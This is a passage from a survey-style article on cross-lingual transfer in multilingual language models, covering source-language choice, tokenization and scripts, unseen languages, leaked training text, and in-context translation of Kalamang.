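English was the best source language for one topic test and a bad one for the other. For tagging, the typologically nearest language was hardly better than English, while choosing the source by an average of several distances helped on four of the five tests. On XNLI, by contrast, choosing by the average of six distances lost only 1.3%, and choosing by typological distance lost 1.9%. The choice of source therefore makes little difference on XNLI, the most widely used test of transfer, at least among its 15 languages.

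Always choosing English as the source language hurt low-resource languages more than well-resourced ones. The loss for low-resource languages was 20 percentage points higher with XLM-R and 32 points higher with mT5. The trained ranker removed this difference. These figures include many languages absent from pretraining, since Taxi1500 alone covers 762 target languages and XLM-R was pretrained on only 100.

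The hidden states can also guide the choice. Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, tested this on 12 African languages with three models built for such languages. To correct for the anisotropy of hidden states, the researchers took the average cosine between translations and subtracted the average over all sentence pairs:

$$\text{cosine gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i \cdot t_i - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} s_i \cdot t_j$$

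Here $s_i$ and $t_i$ are the vectors for a sentence and its translation, scaled to length one. The table compares this measure with genetic distance on the task of finding names. The last two columns give the absolute value of each measure's rank correlation with transfer scores.

| Model | Average cosine gap | Average transfer score | Cosine gap and transfer | Genetic distance and transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
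| AfriBERTa | 0.035 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| AfroXLM-R | 0.010 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Serengeti | 0.004 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Within each model, pairs with a larger cosine gap transferred better. When Idris and colleagues pooled the three models, the correlation became negative (−0.18) because AfriBERTa has the largest cosine gaps and the lowest scores. Pooling models in a survey can therefore reverse the apparent direction of an effect.

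For AfriBERTa, choosing the source language with the largest cosine gap gave the best source for half the target languages, compared with 9% for a random choice. The method worked less well with the other two models, and the results for tweet sentiment were inconclusive. Idris and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that the right source can beat English by up to 14 points on African names, and *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer*, which found that German and Russian often transfer better than English in classification.

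### When direction matters

The distance between two languages is the same in both directions, so distance alone can't explain why transfer works better in one direction than the other. *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers* found a large difference between the two directions for Japanese and Chinese, on the task of labeling each sentence of a scientific abstract as background, objective, method, result or conclusion. Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, scored 0.642 out of 1 when the researchers fine-tuned it on Japanese and tested it on Chinese, but 0.451 in the opposite direction.

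Across 72 language pairs, linguistic similarity had almost no correlation with Qwen's transfer scores (−0.04). Transfer from French to English, a related language, scored 0.355, while transfer from Chinese to Indonesian scored 0.655. The model's performance in the source language predicted transfer better, with a correlation of 0.49 for Qwen and 0.86 for a system built on mBERT.

The researchers attribute the Japanese-Chinese asymmetry to the model being better in some languages than in others. Another possible reason is that only 4 of the 24,649 Chinese sentences had the label "background", so a model fine-tuned on Chinese had almost no chance to learn that label, which occurs regularly in Japanese abstracts. Similarity in label frequencies predicted transfer, and for three of the four models it still did after the researchers accounted for the source-language score.

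The data came from different databases in different countries, so these label frequencies may reflect the customs of particular journals more than the languages. Other apparent differences between languages may also come from the datasets.

### Why correlations can't separate the causes

Grammar, script, data volume, tokenization and source quality could all contribute to the gap, and they vary together across real languages. Most of the languages closest to English in grammar also use the Latin alphabet and have plenty of web text and a large share of the model's vocabulary. Lauscher and colleagues warn that the predictors in their regression are strongly correlated, so the ones it leaves out may also matter.

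Statistics can separate two causes only through languages in which they come apart. If two predictors have a correlation of $r$, the variance of each one's estimated effect grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1 - r^2}$$

compared with uncorrelated predictors. For $r = 0.9$, this is about 5.3, so a survey would need roughly five times as many languages to reach the same precision. XNLI has 14 target languages. Related languages aren't independent observations either, and most surveys include many of them. In *Untangling the Influence of Typology, Data and Model Architecture* (2025), a study of how to rank source languages for tagging, 13 of the 20 target languages are Indo-European.

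Even a much larger survey would miss causes that nobody measured. Typological databases don't record whether a test set contains translation errors or how an annotator divided words, so a regression may attribute such effects to whichever feature happens to correlate with them.

Experiments that change one factor at a time are therefore better evidence, although each covers only a few languages or a small model. They show that data volume matters where text is scarce, and that grammar matters too, though its effect is less certain for the milder differences between real languages. In BERT-style models, script made a large difference only when the word order also differed. Tokenization had a real but probably smaller effect on average XNLI scores, and these averages could hide a larger effect in particular languages. Source quality can matter more than distance when the labelled datasets differ,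 as they did for scientific abstracts.

### Gaps in large language models

Users of large language models usually prompt them in their own language without first fine-tuning them on a source language. This isn't strict zero-shot transfer, because the developers may have trained the model on labelled examples or instructions in the target language, including examples of the same task, and its pretraining text may contain the test itself. Its English and Swahili scores then measure how well it works in each language, but not how much of its Swahili ability came from English.

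The 2026 surveys give little evidence about the size of this difference in the leading models. Ng and colleagues tested XLM-R and mT5 and left newer models to later work. Idris and colleagues tested three encoders with at most 550 million parameters, and the language models in the study of scientific abstracts have 2 to 3 billion parameters. We can't assume that the gaps they found are the same size in models that are far larger and trained on much more text. More parameters should ease the curse of multilinguality, but they don't add training text for languages that have little of it.

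To measure the gap in a leading model, researchers would also have to choose whether to write the instructions in English, as they were for the scientific abstracts, or in the language of the test. This choice doesn't arise with a classifier. A low score could come from misunderstanding the instructions. To isolate transfer, researchers would need a model with a known training history and a task for which they had withheld all examples in the target language.

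## Languages and scripts missing from pretraining

mBERT and XLM-R each cover about 100 of the world's more than 6,500 languages. A sentence in any other language may still contain something familiar. The language may have a close relative in the pretraining data, with many similar words and endings. It may have borrowed words from Spanish or English, and most texts contain names and numerals.

A model can use some clues without knowing the word involved. *AmericasNLI* (Ebrahimi, Mager and colleagues, 2021) gives "Mamay wasipim kachkani" as the Southern Quechua for "Mama, I'm home". The entailed sentence is "Wasinman chayasqanmanta mamanta willarqa" ("He told his mom he had gotten home"). A model that had seen no Quechua could recognise "mama" from Spanish. It could also detect that "wasi" (house) occurs in both sentences, which is weak evidence that the second follows from the first.

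### What the tokenizer preserves

A model can use such clues only if tokenization preserves them. The Faroese word for "book" is "bók", as in Icelandic. A tokenizer trained on text that includes Icelandic splits the word the same way in both languages, so a model pretrained without Faroese starts from vectors it learned on Icelandic.

The Tibetan word for "book", དེབ, also has three characters. If the tokenizer's training text contained no Tibetan, the result depends on its design:

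- BERT's tokenizer replaces a word with one "unknown" symbol if it lacks any of the characters, so different Tibetan words become identical.
- A tokenizer that has the characters but no longer pieces produces three tokens, whose vectors have had little or no training.
- A byte-level tokenizer works on the numbers that computers use to store text. Each Tibetan character takes three bytes, so the word can become nine tokens, and all three characters begin with the same two bytes.

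Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, found that BERT and the English model T5 produced many unknown symbols for some languages in non-Latin scripts. RoBERTa, which has a byte-level tokenizer, produced none. Blevins and Zettlemoyer consider this a likely reason why RoBERTa did better than T5 in languages other than English.

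### Ten Indigenous languages of the Americas

Ebrahimi and colleagues translated part of XNLI into ten languages that were not among the 100 in XLM-R's pretraining data. They fine-tuned the smaller XLM-R on English and tested it on about 750 sentence pairs per language. Its accuracy averaged 38.5%, where guessing would get 33.3%. The same model averaged 74.2% on XNLI's own 15 languages.

With 750 pairs, the standard error is about 1.7 points, so the 36.1% in Aymara could be luck, but the 42.6% in Nahuatl is clearly above chance. When the model received only the second sentence of each pair, its average fell to 33.4%, so its small advantage must have come from comparing the sentences, perhaps by matching words, though the researchers didn't test this. An annotator recovered the original label for 76% of the pairs in Bribri, a language of Costa Rica, compared with 82% in English and 72% in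 Spanish, so poor translation doesn't explain the low scores, at least in Bribri.

The researchers also continued XLM-R's pretraining on raw text in each language before fine-tuning it on English. Separately, they fine-tuned the original XLM-R on examples they had machine-translated from Spanish into each language.

| Language | Zero-shot | With added raw text | With translated task examples |
|---|---|---|---|
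| Quechua | 37.2 | 61.8 | 59.9 |
| Guaraní | 39.5 | 52.4 | 58.9 |
| Nahuatl | 42.6 | 46.2 | 55.3 |
| Aymara | 36.1 | 43.5 | 50.0 |
| Bribri | 39.7 | 38.1 | 51.4 |
| Otomí | 37.8 | 37.0 | 36.0 |
| Average of all ten | 38.5 | 43.7 | 49.1 |

Only the zero-shot column measures transfer to an unseen language. Adding raw text exposes the model to the language without labels, and the translated examples provide labels as well. These translations were very poor, with a BLEU score of at most 3.3, but they raised the average more than raw text did.

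Grammar seems to transfer somewhat better. In *Zero-shot Dependency Parsing with Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Bootstrapping* (2026), a parser built on a smaller version of mBERT linked 39% of words to the right word in unseen languages, compared with 50% in languages with up to 50 megabytes of pretraining text and 68% in those with more than 200 megabytes.

### Further training and transliteration

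Muller, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *When Being Unseen from mBERT is just the Beginning*, studied 15 languages that mBERT lacks. They fine-tuned mBERT on labelled examples in each language, so their tests aren't zero-shot. To see whether mBERT's pretraining on other languages was still useful, they compared it with older recurrent networks trained on the same examples. They also tried continuing mBERT's pretraining on raw text in the language, and converting the text to Latin letters. The table gives some of their scores.

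| Language and task | Recurrent network | mBERT | mBERT with added text | The same, in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faroese, finding names | 44.8 | 52.1 | 58.3 | already Latin |
| Mingrelian, finding names | 48.2 | 53.6 | 68.4 | 62.6 |
| Maltese, parts of speech | 96.0 | 92.0 | 96.4 | already Latin |
| Meadow Mari, finding names | 56.1 | 55.2 | 57.6 | 65.9 |
| Sorani Kurdish, finding names | 80.5 | 70.4 | 75.6 | 82.7 |
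| Uyghur, parsing | 67.9 | 45.5 | 48.9 | 66.8 |

mBERT beat the recurrent networks at once in Faroese, Swiss German, Mingrelian and the Nigerian creole Naija. Each has a relative in mBERT's pretraining data that uses the same script. In Maltese, Wolof, Meadow Mari and several others, mBERT generally needed the added text to get ahead. In Uyghur, Sindhi and Sorani Kurdish, it stayed behind even then. All three use forms of the Arabic script, while Uyghur's relatives in mBERT's data, such as Turkish and Kazakh, use Latin or Cyrillic.

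For Uyghur and Sorani, Muller and colleagues wrote their own conversion rules, which imitate the spelling of Turkish and of Kurmanji, a form of Kurdish written in Latin script. Converting the text raised the Uyghur parsing score by 18 points. The score for tagging Uyghur parts of speech was 89.8 after conversion, but the gain is uncertain because the paper gives two scores for the model before conversion, 77.3 and 88.4.

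mBERT's gain from converting Uyghur to Latin script must have come from what it had learned from other languages, because a model trained only on Uyghur parsed it slightly worse after conversion. Conversion lowered scores for Mingrelian, which is related to Georgian, a language mBERT had learned only in Georgian script. Scores for Arabic, Russian and Japanese, which mBERT had learned in their own scripts, fell by several points on most tasks.

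### Romanizing before pretraining

In *One Form to Transfer Them All*, Zhang, Jencks and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of learning every language in Latin letters from the start. They trained next-token models on English, Spanish, Russian, Polish, Hindi, Urdu, Tamil and Malayalam, once in the original scripts and once romanized. The table gives their largest models' F1 scores for recognising what a user's request is about in four languages missing from pretraining, with no labelled examples in those languages.

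| Language | Script in the pretraining data | Original script | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | yes | 36.1 | 44.4 |
| Arabic | yes, through Urdu | 15.7 | 13.3 |
| Greek | no | 11.6 | 19.3 |
| Bengali | no | 3.6 | 31.2 |

Bengali is related to Hindi and Urdu, but the model transferred almost nothing from them to text in Bengali script. Its byte-level tokenizer could represent any script, but it didn't make a Bengali word look like its Hindi relative. Romanization can make the two look alike, and it raised Bengali nearly to the level of French in the original script. Greek, which has no close relative among the eight languages, gained less from romanization.

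Romanizing only at fine-tuning hurt performance on the pretraining languages. For the largest model, the average over all eight fell from 82.9 to 64.0. When Zhang and colleagues repeated this with English GPT-2 models, which had learned little about most of the other scripts, it helped. As in Muller and colleagues' experiments, the effect depends on which scripts the model learned in pretraining. Romanization also discards information, so a system that generates text may not reliably convert its output back to the original script.

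Other models avoid a fixed vocabulary. Some process single characters or bytes, which makes the input longer and computation slower. Others process pictures of the text, cut into small squares. In *Seeing the Unseen*, Zhang, de Lhoneux and Poelman (2026) adapted two such picture-based models to Tibetan by continuing their pretraining on Tibetan text, so this wasn't zero-shot transfer. On tasks that depend on meaning, adding text in other scripts helped more when those scripts looked more like Tibetan. Script family was a poor guide to this resemblance. Of 41 languages, Khmer looked most like Tibetan and Burmese least, although all three scripts are Brahmic.

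### Whether "unseen" languages are really unseen

Some of the evidence for transfer to unseen languages comes from models whose training text was supposedly all English. Blevins and Zettlemoyer ran a language identifier over the lines of six such corpora, sampling only part of the largest. They estimated that each contained between 300,000 and 406 million non-English tokens. The higher figure is more than the amount of Swahili in XLM-R's corpus. Non-English text made up 0.78% of RoBERTa's training text and 0.22% of T5's.

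In a manual check of 200 flagged lines from each corpus, most did contain other languages, sometimes next to an English translation. In one corpus of stories, however, about a quarter contained only unusual English.

RoBERTa did better in languages with more text leaked into its pretraining data. The accuracy of part-of-speech classifiers trained on its frozen hidden states had a rank correlation of 0.59 to 0.67 with the amount of leaked text in the language, and a weaker correlation of −0.26 to −0.30 with the language's syntactic distance from English. After full fine-tuning on labelled examples in each language, RoBERTa averaged only 2.65 points lower than XLM-R.

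This makes leaked text a likely source of the ability, but Blevins and Zettlemoyer didn't retrain a model on cleaned text to confirm it. They name Artetxe and colleagues' work among the studies that overlooked such leaks, so the frozen "English" layers in that experiment may have been trained on some text in other languages.

English can also leak into corpora of other languages. Zhou and colleagues found that the Swahili corpus they used for monolingual training contained 1.5% English. Language identifiers are also least reliable for rare languages, so failing to detect a language doesn't prove that it is absent.

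A stricter test deliberately leaves a language out of pretraining. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes models whose training data was not meant to include any Acehnese, Wolof or Yoruba. The 8-billion-parameter models scored between 0.1 and 1.5 BLEU when translating these languages into English, a near-total failure. Adding 100 copies of the test sentences and their translations to the training data raised no score above 1.8. The paper suggests that a model needs some ability in a language before it can benefit even from leaked answers.

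### What the model takes an unseen language to be

In the averaging formula, the weights $p(\ell \mid w)$ cover only the pretraining languages, so an ideal predictor would treat Faroese text as a mixture of the languages that make its tokens most likely, probably with a large share for Icelandic. If a text is equally improbable in every known language, $p(w \mid \ell)$ cancels out of Bayes' rule and leaves

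$$p(\ell \mid w) = p(\ell)$$

The predictor then falls back on how common each language was in training.

Ordinary language identifiers have the same limitation. *Automatic Language Identification in Texts* (2018) warns that a classifier without an "unknown" option has to pick a language, perhaps arbitrarily. *Is It Navajo?* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that Google's identifier, which doesn't support Navajo, labelled Navajo text as about twenty other languages. A simple classifier trained on Navajo and those languages was 97% to 100% accurate, so the text was easy to recognise.

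There is little direct evidence on where multilingual text models represent an unseen language. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, studied a related case in Llama 3.2 1B, using 70 sentences that are correct in both Spanish and Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). In most layers, the average hidden state of these sentences lay between the averages for the two languages. It was closer to Portuguese in the first layers and closer to Spanish from the fourth layer on. An unseen Romance language might end up in the same region, but the experiment didn't include one.

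Muller and colleagues believe that mBERT matches an unseen language to known relatives in the same script. Converting the text to another script helped with Uyghur and hurt with Mingrelian, which fits this idea. However, they measured only task scores, and the conversion also changes how the tokenizer splits Uyghur words, which could account for part of the gain.

Speech models provide clearer evidence that a wrong guess about the language affects the output. *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models* (2026) tests two systems that transcribe speech sounds on recordings in 43 unseen languages. A probe that could choose among 16 known languages assigned 28 or 29 of the 43 to Thai, which the paper describes as a default more than a sign of similarity. Still, when the probe was more confident, the systems recognised 5 to 6 percentage points fewer of the sounds missing from the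 assigned language, and more often replaced them with sounds from that language. They were also slightly better at the sounds that the assigned language shares, so a general drop in audio quality wouldn't explain the pattern.

For text models, a direct test would compare an unseen language's hidden states with those of related languages, then repeat the comparison in a model pretrained without those related languages.

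### Adding 1,700 languages at the end

Developers can also include more languages in pretraining. Marone, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *mmBERT*, trained an encoder on 60 languages, then 110, and finally 1,833. They used the full set only for the last 100 billion of about 3 trillion tokens. They expected the encoder to learn languages with little text quickly by building on related ones, such as Icelandic for Faroese.

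To measure the benefit, they compared versions whose last stage covered either 110 or 1,833 languages. They fine-tuned both on English question answering and tested them in Faroese and Tigrinya, a Semitic language of Eritrea and Ethiopia. Adding the extra languages raised the F1 score by 15.4 points in Faroese and 12.1 in Tigrinya. The percentage gains they report imply that scores rose from about 59 to 75 in Faroese and from about 18 to 30 in Tigrinya.

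The lower scores are the zero-shot results for unseen languages. The Faroese score of 59 is high, which is consistent with an advantage from a familiar script and close relatives, but Marone and colleagues did not train a version without Icelandic to test this. The higher scores also involve no labelled examples in the target language, but by then the model had seen unlabelled text in both languages. Faroese and Tigrinya are the only late additions tested in this way, because few of the others have good test data. Pretraining on 1,833 languages still leaves out more than 4,000 others.

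### A dictionary in the prompt

Many of the remaining languages have too little text for pretraining. *Out of Parameters, Saved by Syntax* (2026) states that even the leading models can't translate some of them unaided, including Owens Valley Paiute and Kalamang, a language of West Papua, though the near-zero Kalamang result it cites dates from 2024. To help a model with such a language, researchers put a description of the language in the prompt. The standard Kalamang test, as *Cartridges* (2025) describes it, provides a grammar book, a word list and translated sentences.

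Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) measured how much each kind of material contributes in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to translate languages other than Kalamang with such material in the prompt, rewarding it for translations close to the correct ones. They then tested it on Kalamang. Each row of the table is a separate model, trained and tested with the same kinds of material. The scores measure overlap with the correct translation in short character sequences, on a scale of 0 to 100, and even a wrong translation gets some points.

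| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, translated sentences and grammar | 34.6 | 38.4 |
| No grammar | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| No translated sentences | 27.3 | 29.3 |
| No dictionary | 26.3 | 31.5 |
| None of these | 17.0 | 19.7 |

*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) tests the example sentences in the Kalamang grammar book separately from its explanations. According to *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026), only the example sentences improved the translations. Removing the explanations made almost no difference. The models therefore seem to learn much more from word pairs and examples than from rules.

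In one test, Šnajdr and colleagues' model translated a Kalamang sentence meaning "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold". Without the added material, its output was "Rustam sees and hears the sound", in which only the name is correct. With the material, its output was "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold".

These prompts contain translated examples in the language, so this is not strictly zero-shot transfer, even though the model's parameters stay fixed during the test. Prompting can still be the most practical option. *A Komi-Yazva--Russian Parallel Corpus and Evaluation Protocol* (2026) cites evidence that it can beat fine-tuning when fewer than 100 translated sentences exist.

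Testing models on artificial languages ensures that they did not see those languages in pretraining. In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026), models translated between pairs of artificial languages, with the complete grammar in the prompt. Accuracy fell markedly with larger grammars and longer sentences. The most common errors were choosing the wrong word from the target vocabulary, inventing words and leaving source words untranslated.
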